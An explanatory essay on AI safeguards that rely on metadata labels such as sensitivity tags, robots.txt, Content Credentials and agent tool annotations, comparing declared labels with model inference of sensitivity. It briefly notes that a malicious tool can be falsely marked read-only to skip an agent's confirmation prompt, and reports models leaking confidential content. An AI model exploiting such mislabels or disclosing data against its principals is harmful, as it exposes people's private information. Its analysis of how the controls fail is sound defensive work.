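# AI safety controls that depend on metadata humans rarely maintain

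## How safety controls come to depend on labels people must maintain

Many safeguards on AI systems check a label attached to an item instead of examining the item itself. Examples of such labels are a website's file of instructions for crawlers, the "Confidential" tag on a document, and the signed record showing that software generated an image. These labels are metadata, which is information that accompanies an item's content without being part of it. A safeguard that acts on metadata is a metadata-dependent control. Checking a label takes a computer almost no time, but these controls work only if somebody wrote the label, got it right and kept it up to date.

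Suppose an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, to summarise a shared folder. The company uses a type of rule that Microsoft documents, in which an administrator picks certain labels, such as Highly Confidential and Personal, and Copilot keeps the content of files and emails with those labels out of its answers. The folder contains a salary spreadsheet that its creator in human resources never labelled. Because the file has no label, the rule doesn't apply, and the summary includes the finance director's salary.

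The rule worked as designed, since it does not look for salary figures. Microsoft offers another rule that searches for sensitive content such as card numbers, but in Copilot it checks the text a user types into the prompt, not the files in the folder. Copilot runs with the permissions of the person asking, so the employee could already have opened the spreadsheet by hand. Somebody had shared the folder too widely, which mattered less before Copilot arrived because few people went looking. Press reporting carried by the technology news site Slashdot in November 2024 described real companies with this problem. Their IT departments had chosen "allow all" for the HR software to avoid having to name users, and after Copilot was introduced, employees found they could reach HR documents and an executive's inbox. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* advises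 administrators to make sure content has a label before Copilot accesses it.

### The parts of a control

The salary case has five parts that recur in every control of this kind. Someone writes a label. The label travels with the item, either inside the file or at an agreed place nearby. Software reads the label. A rule sets what the software does with each possible value. A default on absence sets what it does when it finds no label, which in the salary case was to go ahead.

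The tags in that case are sensitivity labels. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, they are stored in clear text in the metadata of a file or email, so other companies' software can read them. An employee can choose a label by hand, an administrator can set a default for new documents, or software can apply one when it detects certain content.

A much older label is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that lists which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) are asked to stay out of some or all of the site. Martijn Koster devised it in 1994, and *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, later made it a formal internet specification. Site owners now use it to refuse AI training, but they often don't write it themselves. Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal* (2026) explains that most websites leave the file to their publishing software, shop platform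 or hosting company.

Licence and consent fields record what a rights holder or a data subject has agreed to. IPTC (2023), a standards body for the news and photo trade, added a "Data Mining" field to image file metadata so that rights owners can allow or prohibit AI training.

Content Credentials are cryptographically signed metadata about how a media file was made and edited. According to C2PA (2025), the industry coalition behind the standard, each one contains statements by a signer, a signature that exposes tampering and a binding that ties the record to that exact file.

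AI agents act by calling outside programs, or tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's developer attach four yes-or-no hints, known as annotations: whether the tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. An agent's host software might then skip the confirmation box for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one.

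The designers of these labels chose very different rules for what to do when a preference or annotation is missing. Under the specification by Koster and colleagues, a crawler that gets a "not found" reply when it requests robots.txt may access everything on the server. If the server returns an internal error instead, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits, at least temporarily. The owner has expressed no preference in either case, so access depends only on the error code. The Model Context Protocol treats a tool without annotations as destructive and open to the outside world by default. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft internet standard, records a missing preference as "unknown" and does not specify what should follow. IPTC warns that the absence of a prohibition does not amount to permission, which is a sensible legal caution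 but gives a crawler's programmer little guidance.

### Four ways a label fails

Sometimes nobody sets the label. IPTC surveys the metadata on publishers' websites and checks for a signed entry stating whether AI developers may train on an image. IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* lists only one publisher out of 502 with any such images, IPTC itself, which has four.

A label can also be wrong from the start or become wrong later. The developer of a malicious tool can mark it read-only even though it deletes files, and honest people mislabel things by mistake. A correct label can become outdated when the document changes. Policy changes may not reach old files either. Microsoft notes that when an administrator edits the settings behind a sensitivity label, documents that already have the label keep the earlier version.

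Other labels get lost as content moves between systems. IPTC's field stays with an image only if none of those systems strips out embedded metadata. Content Credentials have a related weakness, since editing a file with software that doesn't update the record leaves a gap in the history. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) notes that a page redirect can erase a preference the owner had stated.

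Finally, the receiving software may ignore a label that is present and correct. Koster and colleagues state that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization"; crawlers are only requested to honour them. Software may ignore a label deliberately, but it may also do so unintentionally. Keller and Thomson point out that a recipient will be unaware of any preference expressed through a method it has not implemented. Bugs can also cause software to ignore labels. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* describes one that led Copilot Chat to return content from emails labelled confidential.

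An item gets its protection from the label only if it escapes all four failures, so the share of items protected is a product:

share protected = P(set) × P(correct, if set) × P(survives, if set and correct) × P(obeyed, if set, correct and surviving)

"Correct" here means that the label calls for the protection the item needs. Take 1,000 items that all need protection, with invented rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8:

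| Step | Rate (invented) | Items still on track | Items lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sets the label | 0.9 | 900 | 100 |
| The label is correct | 0.9 | 810 | 90 |
| The label survives transit | 0.6 | 486 | 324 |
| The software obeys it | 0.8 | 389 | 97 |

Together, these rates mean the control protects about 39% of the items, though none of them looks disastrous alone. The other 61% get the default treatment or something no better. A mislabelled item gets the treatment meant for a different sort of item, and software that ignores labels treats every item as unlabelled.

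Because the rates multiply, improving a step that already works well adds little protection. If every writer in the example always set a label, the protected share would rise only from 39% to 43%, whereas it would rise to 65% if every label survived transit. A control meant to protect 90% of items needs all four rates to average about 97%.

Each rate in the formula has to describe only the items that got through the previous steps. The failures therefore don't have to be independent, but multiplying figures from separate studies is risky. A survey might find that 60% of all labelled images keep their labels, while the figure for correctly labelled images is higher, perhaps because publishers who label carefully also use software that preserves labels.

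So far the arithmetic includes only misses (false negatives), which are items that needed protection and did not get it. A control can also raise false alarms (false positives) by restricting or flagging items without need. The balance between the two depends largely on how the software treats unlabelled items by default. If the software in the example refused every unlabelled item, it could protect many of the 424 items that lost their label or never had one. This would do little for items with a wrong label, and nothing where the software ignores the rules. It would also block every harmless document that nobody had labelled, and most offices have a great many of those.

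### Facts and decisions

There are two kinds of label, and they fail in different ways. A descriptive label states a fact about an item, for example that it contains health data or that AI made it. In principle, someone can check the label against the item. Anyone who opens a salary spreadsheet can see that it lists salaries, and a developer can run a tool in a test environment to see whether it deletes anything.

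A permission signal states someone's decision, such as "do not train on this". The content itself doesn't reveal that decision. A photograph of a lighthouse looks the same whether or not the photographer agreed to its use in training. A model might find a sentence in the surrounding website's terms of use that forbids AI training, but it would still be relying on a declaration. An opt-out is a permission signal that refuses a use that would otherwise be allowed. If the opt-out is lost, a later check of the content can't detect that it ever existed.

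C2PA's own standard keeps checkable facts about a file separate from people's decisions about how it may be used. After a European consultation referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions" (TDM is text and data mining), C2PA (2026) replied that its specification has no standard entry of that kind and that such technologies are out of scope. Third parties can add their own entries, however. The Creator Assertions Working Group's draft *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) defines one in which a person states whether others may use a file for data mining or AI training. This entry goes inside the same signed record, which can therefore contain both facts that can be checked and a decision that can't. C2PA states that a valid credential shows that the record is well formed, free of tampering and from a trusted signer, not that its contents are true.

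The person who sets a permission signal may also have no right to set it. A website's owner often does not hold the rights to what appears on the site, and a rights holder may have no say over the site's robots.txt file. Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in that file implies only that it came from a server. A crawler can therefore receive a signal intact and obey it exactly, even if the photographer or novelist whose work it covers had no part in the decision.

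A sensitivity label such as "Confidential" partly describes what is in a document and partly records an organisation's decision about who may see it. A model could recognise a table of salaries, but it could not tell from the table that the board had voted last week to publish it.

### Why the labels go unwritten

Decades before AI assistants existed, Grudin (1988) described the underlying problem in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, which examines why software for group work, or computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), kept disappointing its buyers. His opening example is automatic meeting scheduling. A manager names the people to invite, and the program searches their electronic calendars for a free hour. The manager benefits, but the subordinates have to keep calendars they would not otherwise use, and most of them don't. An empty calendar is a missing label, and the program treats it by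 default as permission to book, so it finds all their hours open and schedules a meeting that causes conflicts.

In the salary case, too, one person does the work and others benefit. Marking the spreadsheet would have taken the HR employee only a few seconds, but they would have to do the same for every file they make, and the people protected are the colleagues listed in it. A photographer who opts out by filling in the data-mining field does so for their own protection. Their incentive is still weakened because the work is certain, while the benefit depends on strangers' software preserving the field and then following it.

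Even people who benefit from accurate labels don't always write them. In *Metacrap*, a polemic against the hope that people would describe their own web pages reliably, Doctorow (2001) blames carelessness as well as laziness and dishonesty. Sellers on eBay lose money when buyers can't find their listings, yet a search for "plam" still turned up nine "Plam Pilots", misspelled listings for Palm handheld computers. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that Grudin's account of who does the work and who benefits leaves out carelessness.

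Grudin's preferred remedy was to ensure that everyone who does the work benefits from it, or at least to reduce the work. He doubted that organisations would rewrite people's jobs for the sake of one application. Office software can enforce labelling more easily, by refusing to save a file or send an email until the user picks a label, or by filling one in automatically. Microsoft offers both options and warns that, without training, both can lead to inaccurate labelling. A hurried employee picks any label that will dismiss the prompt. In the formula, the share of items labelled rises and the share of labels that are correct falls, but the administrator's coverage report shows only the rise.

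There are three broad views on what to do about labels that people don't maintain. One is to keep relying on what people declare and make declarations easier to write, carry and understand, which is the purpose of a shared vocabulary like Keller and Thomson's. Another is to let a model infer from content and context what the label should have been. Doctorow made a related claim earlier, that metadata gathered by observation is far more reliable than metadata people write to get their documents found. The third is to treat a missing label as a refusal, because, as *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* argues, an opt-out system in practice opts everyone in by default.

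## The case for relying on what people declare

The case for declared labels is strongest for permission signals, because an item's content doesn't reveal what its owner decided. Suppose 1,000 photographers each post a very similar picture of a lighthouse, and 300 of them don't want their pictures used for training. A model given only the pictures can't distinguish those 300 from the rest. It would be most accurate if it labeled every picture "allowed", which would be correct 70% of the time but would miss all 300 objections.

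Context would improve the guess. For instance, if the objectors tend to sell prints, a model could check whether the site has a shop. But even an accurate guess about what someone would say isn't permission. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask.

Decisions can also depend on things outside the item, such as private agreements and the purpose of the use. Keller and Thomson allow private agreements to override a public preference, so a newspaper can refuse training to everyone and still sell a licence to one developer. Their vocabulary is under discussion in AIPREF, a working group on AI preferences at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes an objection that changed the group's approach: AI is a technique, so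 asking whether software may use AI on a page is like asking whether it may use the Python programming language. Publishers have more reason to care what the software is for. A publisher that wants to appear in search results but not in training data can write "train-ai=n, search=y".

EU lawmakers accepted the same premise in their 2019 copyright directive, which leaves it to rights holders to reserve their works from data mining.

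Descriptive labels need a different defence, because a model can at least try to check a fact. The defence is that whoever made an item knows things the finished item may not reveal. An author knows whether a model drafted a paragraph, for example, even if the text contains no clue. C2PA's members rely on this argument when they have a camera or editing program sign a record of its own work. A proposal from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, would similarly provide a way to declare how far AI was involved in making a web page. Anyone can join such a group, and its proposals are not W3C standards. However, an author who expects readers to think less of AI-written text has a reason to leave the declaration out.

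### Audits, courts and costs

A declaration leaves a record that other people can check. If a site's robots.txt file disallowed a folder on Monday and a crawler fetched pages from it on Tuesday, the site's owner can see the visit in the server's log, provided the crawler was correctly identified. A developer who relied on a model's judgment that the owner wouldn't mind would have no comparable evidence to show.

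This argument is weaker for the newer signals than for robots.txt. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that participants agreed to keep access to content strictly separate from its later use, and to cover only use. A publisher can tell from its server log that a crawler fetched an article, but not whether the developer then trained a model on it.

Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, tries to recover some of the lost evidence. A site publishes its conditions for each purpose, such as search or training, and a crawler signs each request along with the purpose it claims. The server checks the signature and the conditions before it sends the page, then issues a signed receipt. If a company declares "search" but never sends the site any visitors, the receipts help show the mismatch. Chowdhury acknowledges that a signature proves who made a declaration but not that it is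 true, and that the exchange cannot prevent training once the page has left the server.

Whether a court would enforce a declaration is unsettled. Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, argue that in common-law countries a robots.txt file can form a unilateral contract, which a person accepts by acting rather than by signing. The site's owner offers access on stated terms, and a company accepts them by sending its crawler. They cite *Register.com v. Verio*, in which a US appeals court held that someone who takes a benefit while knowing its conditions has accepted them, and a Canadian ruling that a company can't escape liability by automating its visits. They think a robots.txt file more likely than not forms a contract, but concede that only litigation can settle the question.

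A contract also needs consideration, meaning each side must give something of value. Chang and He suggest that the owner gains traffic and visibility, especially from search engines. This is less true of AI crawlers. Chowdhury reports figures from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, showing that Google fetched about five pages for every visitor it sent back in mid-2026. Anthropic fetched just under 2,000, even after a steep fall. Such ratios can overstate the imbalance because visits from apps often go uncounted, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest because it sells tools for charging crawlers. The law also doesn't require a fair exchange, so one visitor might be enough. Still, a crawler that only gathers training data sends back no visitors, so the owner would have to point to some other benefit.

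Courts may also hold a missing declaration against the owner. Chang and He read *Field v. Google*, a 2006 US copyright case, as implicitly requiring owners to publish a robots.txt file with exclusions if they want to avoid granting an implied licence. If they are right, a declaration is valuable even where nobody has a general duty to obey it, because an owner who doesn't make one may lose a claim.

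Declared signals also take little computation to read. A crawler can process "train-ai=n" without running a model on the page, and two crawlers that follow the same specification will interpret it the same way. Even Chowdhury's much more demanding exchange, which includes signatures and receipts, added only 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request in tests on a single virtual processor.

Simple rules can also settle conflicts between declarations. Under Keller and Thomson's draft, a refusal from any source beats a permission, and a permission beats silence. If a website allows training but the metadata inside a photograph refuses it, the refusal applies. This helps photographers whose work appears on somebody else's site, but the site's refusal would also override the permission of a photographer who wants to be in the training data.

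Relying on declared labels can also protect privacy. A model has to process a document to judge whether it is confidential, whereas software can read a "Confidential" tag without processing the contents. This matters much more for medical records or private messages than for public web pages. The benefit exists only if a person, or a program that already had to handle the document, wrote the label. If software scans every file to decide which ones need labels, it performs the inspection that the labels were meant to avoid.

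### Where the AIPREF drafts stand

The IETF set up AIPREF in January 2025 and expected it to finish by September. A final call for comments that month drew the objection about techniques and purposes, along with others, and the group had to rethink its approach. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group's charter page, then listed August 2026 as the date for two documents, the vocabulary and an explanation of how to attach preferences to content through robots.txt and the headers that servers send with each page. The group missed that date too, and the September 2026 draft of the vocabulary carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus.

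That draft has three categories. "AI training" means using an item to change the learned parameters of a generative model. "AI use" means giving such a model an item that the user did not supply directly, as when a chatbot fetches a news article to answer a question. "Search" means linking people to the item's original location, and excludes generated summaries. A site that refuses training but allows search still lets the search company train models on its pages if those models are used only for search.

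According to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), the group is close to agreeing on training and has mostly settled on a definition of search, but "AI use" remains contentious. Even the nearly settled parts have changed. At the April meeting, a poll favoured a training category covering AI models in general. Some participants feared that a narrower one would let developers train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate content. By September the text had returned to generative models only.

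A simpler signal may overtake the official drafts. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a proposal by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. A robots.txt file groups its rules under the names of crawlers. Kelley's proposal would let site owners name a purpose instead, so a few lines could refuse AI training by every crawler that recognises the term. Site owners would no longer have to keep adding new crawlers to a list, and many existing crawlers could read the file with little modification.

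The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, which lets anyone submit a draft. Cooper expects this may not matter if the largest companies support it, and all four have committed to do so by 2027. She also points out that the proposal has no equivalent setting for search, although its backers include the two companies that handle nearly all web searches. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the company's participation a "voluntary effort".

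The official drafts are voluntary too. Keller and Thomson write that a recipient of a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it, and AIPREF's charter rules out work on technical enforcement or on auditing AI training. At the April meeting, one participant wanted the vocabulary to state that a website's terms of use legally override its machine-readable preferences. Others replied that the law differs between countries and that the IETF has no mandate to settle it. Later, on November 25, co-chair Nottingham (2026) warned members in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* that the chairs would moderate sustained arguments about competition law.

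AIPREF's supporters can reasonably argue that a standards body should define what a signal means and leave legislators to decide who must obey it. The EU has already taken part of that second step. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to respect machine-readable preferences. Elsewhere, a publisher who writes "train-ai=n" depends mostly on the goodwill of whoever reads the signal.

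### Four earlier schemes

The web's standards bodies and browser makers have tried declared signals before, with mixed results.

| Scheme | Who declared what | Who was supposed to act on it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICS (1996) | Websites rated their own content, for example for violence | Filters that parents switched on | Most sites never rated themselves |
| P3P (2002) | Websites summarised their privacy practices in code | Browsers deciding whether to accept cookies | Many sites sent invalid summaries |
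| Do Not Track (2009 onwards) | Browsers asked sites not to track the user | Websites and advertisers, voluntarily | Most ignored the request |
| Global Privacy Control (2020) | Browsers told sites not to sell the user's data | Businesses, under the law of some US states | Regulators have penalised companies that ignored it |

The W3C developed the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) in response to demands for laws against indecent material online. A site's owner could fill in a questionnaire and receive a label with scores for nudity, sex, violence and language. Outside organisations could also publish labels for sites they didn't own. Internet Explorer included a filter that read the labels and, once a parent switched it on, blocked unrated pages by default. But few sites had ratings, and their owners gained little from filling in the form, much like the subordinates in Grudin's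 calendar example. A parent therefore had to either block most of the web or let through almost everything the filter was meant to check.

With P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, site owners did have a reason to write the label. By default, Internet Explorer 6 blocked many cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, unless they sent a "compact policy", a string of short codes describing what the company did with personal data. *Token Attempt* (Leon and colleagues, 2010) examined compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. Some were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites had the same invalid policy, which web pages had recommended as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. That policy worked, and 98% of all the invalid policies prevented cookies from being blocked under the browser's default settings.

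The study's figure covers only policies that were malformed or contradicted themselves, so it leaves out any that were well formed but untrue. Google later sent a header stating in plain English that it was not a P3P policy. Internet Explorer ignored the words it didn't recognise and accepted the cookie because the header contained no term it was set to block. The browser's strict treatment of missing policies had led companies to send meaningless ones, and treating a missing label as a refusal could have the same effect.

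Keller and Thomson's draft handles bad input more cautiously, treating a malformed preference as "unknown" rather than "allowed". This offers no protection if the crawler's operator treats "unknown" as permission. The format is also case-sensitive. If a site owner types "Train-AI=n, search=n", the capital letters prevent software from reading any of the line, so the owner has expressed no preference about either use.

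Do Not Track spared users from having to label each page visit themselves. They ticked a box once, and the browser then added a request not to track them to every visit. Nearly all the trouble was on the receiving end. A W3C working group spent years arguing over what counted as tracking. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default, and advertisers said they didn't have to respect a choice users hadn't made. California required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but not to obey it. When the W3C closed the group in 2019, most sites still ignored the request.

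Global Privacy Control is technically almost the same, but some US states have given it legal force. California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a valid request not to sell the user's personal information. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state attorney general's allegations, which included ignoring these requests. Colorado has required businesses to honour the signal since July 2024. The legal duty is probably the main reason for the difference, but Global Privacy Control is also a narrower request, and legislators had already defined what selling data meant, so companies had less room to argue about what the user wanted. It is unclear from one penalty how many other businesses comply.

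### What the defenders reply, and how to test it

Defenders of declared signals conclude from this record that software should write the labels and the law should bind those who read them. Cranor, who led the W3C's work on P3P, argued similarly in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2012) that standard formats for privacy choices need incentives and enforcement. PICS and P3P relied on site owners to write accurate labels with little help or supervision. Do Not Track automated the labels but did not oblige anyone to obey them. Global Privacy Control combines automation with legal obligation, and California is extending the automation with a law that requires browsers to offer an opt-out setting from January 2027.

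This reading of the four cases is persuasive, but it fits some labels better than others. A camera can record that it took a photograph without anyone deciding anything. Software that fills in a permission signal may be making the holder's decision instead of recording it, which is what advertisers accused Microsoft of doing. If so, the argument that only the holder can decide counts against the automated label. A tool can avoid this objection by asking the holder once and repeating the answer everywhere, as a browser does after a user ticks the box.

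The reply also leaves out labels that disappear between the writer and the reader. In the invented example from the previous section, 39% of items received protection. If software set every label and the law made every reader obey, the figure would rise only to 54%, because 10% of labels would still be wrong and 40% of the correct ones would be lost. Browser signals avoid most of this loss because they go straight to the website with each request. A preference attached to a photograph has to survive every program and website that handles the file, and a law that binds only AI developers doesn't cover those intermediaries.

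If the defenders are right, labels that software writes as a by-product of other work should be far more common than labels people write by hand, and no less accurate. Readers should also obey the same signal more often where a law or binding commitment requires it, and more often still where a regulator has punished somebody for ignoring it. Where software writes the labels but readers have no obligation to obey them, there should be plenty of labels that readers ignore, as happened with Do Not Track.

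The defenders' case would be weaker if automatic labels proved common but often wrong, because automation would then have improved little besides coverage. It would also be weaker if companies with a legal duty to heed signals ignored them about as often as companies without one, or if most labels were lost in transit, which neither half of the defenders' remedy addresses.

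## The case for letting models judge sensitivity themselves

The basic argument for letting models infer sensitivity is that they can use a document's contents even when its label is missing. The salary spreadsheet in the first section had no tag, but a language model could still have recognised that it listed names next to pay.

A model that judged sensitivity by reading the items would replace the first three steps in the earlier formula. In the invented example, 514 of the 1,000 items dropped out at those steps, whereas a model could assess all 1,000. It would match the labels if it recognised about 49% of the items that need protection, although it might also flag many that don't. The fourth rate would still apply, because software that ignores labels can also ignore a model's judgment.

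Models can also read far more than people will ever label. According to *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026), people in most organisations still decide by hand whether each document as a whole is sensitive. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025), which introduces a test of how well models follow a company's access rules, points out that many files mix sensitive and harmless material. A single decision to block or release such a file will either withhold harmless material or expose sensitive material. A model could instead summarise the travel budget in a spreadsheet and leave out the salaries.

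A judgment made on request can account for what has changed since the document was written. A merger plan is secret until the companies announce it, and after that its tag is wrong until someone removes it. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) describes a harder case. A scheduling service may properly receive the details of a medical appointment, but those details might expose the patient's condition when combined with data the service already holds. The paper's system gives the model that judges each release a record of what the recipient has already received. The document's author could not have put that information on a label, because it depends on later disclosures.

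Several researchers and companies support some version of letting models judge what is sensitive. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI agent can't rely on users to list what it should keep private, because users routinely overshare and often disagree about what is sensitive. Mireshghallah, in *From Black and White to Gray*, objects to companies writing one fixed set of privacy rules for everybody. A model should not give out a private person's address, for example, but it should give out the address of the nearest hospital. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* (November 2025) makes a similar case for AI agents. An assistant booking a medical appointment should pass on the patient's name and relevant history but not unnecessary insurance details. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that classify content under whatever policy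 a developer writes.

These arguments are mostly about what models could do. Mireshghallah concedes that current models are bad at such judgments. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) also reports simulated conversations in which characters played by models disclosed information to people with no right to it.

### Contextual integrity

Much of this work relies on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, by Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and other Google researchers (2024), suggested early on that the theory could steer AI assistants. Even a critical article, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, accepts that contextual integrity may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in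 law and computer science.

For Nissenbaum, privacy is intact as long as information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting. It doesn't require secrecy, since hospitals, schools and banks can't work without sharing information about people. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it passes).

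Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, uses "transmission principle" to mean the terms on which information passes from one party to another. In her example, a mortgage applicant signs a waiver so that a credit bureau can send their credit report to the bank. If the bureau sent the bank the same report without the waiver, the terms would be different and the applicant could reasonably object. Besides consent, the terms can include confidentiality, a legal requirement, a sale or a judge's warrant.

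Suppose a family doctor writes in a letter that a patient has epilepsy. In each row below, the sender is the doctor, the subject is the patient and the information is the diagnosis.

| Recipient | Terms | Does the flow fit the usual norms of health care? |
|---|---|---|
| A neurologist | In confidence, to treat the patient | Yes |
| The patient's employer | The employer asked, and the patient doesn't know | No |
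| The patient's employer | The patient asked the doctor to write, to arrange safer duties | Yes |
| A marketing company | The doctor sells the information | No |

A "Confidential" tag on the letter describes only the type of information, not the other parameters. If software blocks every letter with that tag, the neurologist can't read it. A "doctors only" tag fixes this but blocks the letter the patient asked to have sent to an employer. If someone adds employers to the tag, the employer who asked without the patient's knowledge also gets the diagnosis. The two employer rows differ only in their terms, and the patient may have made the request months after the doctor wrote the letter. Nissenbaum writes that attempts to reduce privacy to a class of "sensitive" information are "doomed to fail".

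But a label can hold more than one word. Nissenbaum allows that designers can simplify in a closed setting such as a hospital, where the subject is nearly always the patient and the possible recipients are few. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) build a label with fields for the type of information, the roles that may receive it and the principle behind the rule. A separate list records which staff are responsible for which patients, and a program checks the label and the list before it releases anything. This could easily handle the neurologist and the marketing company. It could also handle the patient's request, but only if somebody updated the records when the patient made it, and people often skip that kind of work.

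Contextual integrity sets out what a judgment of sensitivity has to consider, but it doesn't supply the norms or imply that a model should make the judgment. Nissenbaum thinks specialists in each field are best placed to help identify the norms, and notes that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life. Supporters of inference could answer that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has absorbed many of the unwritten norms.

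Nissenbaum, however, tests existing norms against the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In medicine, confidentiality helps protect health, because patients who fear disclosure may lie to their doctors or stay away, endangering other people as well as themselves. The same purpose can justify overriding a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports a contagious disease to public health officials. A model that has only learned what people usually do could fail to apply these tests. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* that existing work on language models has adopted the framework without its fundamental tenets.

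### How a system infers

The simplest method is pattern matching, which suits identifiers with a fixed format. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* explains how it works in the company's office products. The software searches text for a main element, such as nine digits that could be a US social security number. For some identifiers it also runs a checksum, a calculation that catches invalid numbers. It then looks for supporting evidence nearby, such as a date of birth within 250 characters. It labels each match as low, medium or high confidence, depending on how much supporting evidence it found.

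The administrator's rule sets the confidence level at which a match triggers an action. Counting only high-confidence matches produces fewer false alarms but more misses than also accepting low-confidence ones.

Pattern matching is much less useful for the epilepsy letter because a diagnosis has no fixed format. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) argues that matching character patterns can't reliably establish whether a patient diagnosis or a military order is sensitive.

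According to Microsoft's *Learn about trainable classifiers*, the software learns to recognise a type of content from hundreds of examples, regardless of whether an item contains a particular string. A typical classifier gives a document a score for each category. If a letter scores 0.83 for "medical record", it would be labelled as one at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

Classifiers can also work on individual words. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which marks words in a text as belonging to one of eight categories, including private addresses, account numbers and passwords. It then joins neighbouring marked words into passages that software can black out. It uses the surrounding text, so it can treat a business's public phone number differently from a private person's. Developers can adjust its settings to catch more personal data, but it then masks more harmless text too.

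*Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* warns that training documents often contain their own classification markings in the text. A classifier trained on them may learn to spot the word "Confidential" rather than whatever made the document confidential. It would then score well on other marked documents but fail on unmarked ones, which are the documents whose sensitivity must be inferred.

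The third method gives a language model a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the content, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which have to learn the policy from labelled examples. If a company changes its policy on salary data, it has to retrain a traditional classifier, but with gpt-oss-safeguard it can edit the written policy.

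A model still can't judge a flow from a policy and a document alone, because the answer also depends on who is asking and why. Before an agent sends a message, Microsoft's PrivacyChecker adds this context by prompting the model to list each piece of information the message would pass on, along with all five of Nissenbaum's parameters. The model marks each flow "allow" or "withhold" and gives a reason. A developer can add rules such as "keep phone number private". The agent then writes the message using only what the model allowed. In Microsoft's example, an email may include a person's résumé but not their social security number.

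To judge the epilepsy letter, the model would need the letter, the employer's message, the clinic's policy and any request from the patient. If the patient made the request by phone and nobody wrote it down, the model would probably refuse, so a missing record can cause errors even when the model judges sensitivity itself.

The threshold is harder to locate here because "withhold" doesn't come with a score. A developer can ask the model to rate its confidence, run it several times and require the verdicts to agree, or state in the policy that doubtful cases go to a person.

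Computing power limits how much a language model can read. OpenAI says that its reasoning approach is hard to apply to everything on a platform, and that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. The company so uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the slower model examines. Screening every item this way takes less computing power, but the slower model cannot correct the classifiers' mistakes on items they wrongly pass over.

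### Objections and replies

A model must read a document to judge its sensitivity, which is the basis of the earlier privacy objection. Supporters of inference reply that who runs the model matters more than whether it reads the document. Privacy Filter can run on the user's own machine, so the unmasked text doesn't have to leave it. Mireshghallah proposes keeping private data with small local models and using larger remote ones only for general questions. In terms of contextual integrity, a program that reads a letter on the clinic's own computer and returns only "withhold" creates a very different information flow from one that sends the letter to an outside company. People may still object to any scanning, and Microsoft lets customers disable it for their data. The reply also works poorly on the web, because a model can't judge a page until a crawler has fetched it, whereas the crawler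 can read robots.txt beforehand.

Audits and appeals are a more serious difficulty. Under the system that Thornton and colleagues propose, the same request always gets the same answer unless the labels or records change, and an administrator can trace a wrong refusal to one rule or label and correct it. When Thornton's team had language models label the same documents repeatedly with identical instructions, some access decisions changed between runs. OpenAI points out that developers can review its model's reasoning, which is more than a bare "Confidential" tag offers. But that reasoning is model output too, and may not be what caused the verdict. Rewording the policy to fix one mistake could also change decisions that nobody had complained about. These problems matter more for a medical record, where a patient may be entitled to an explanation, than for a summary of an office folder.

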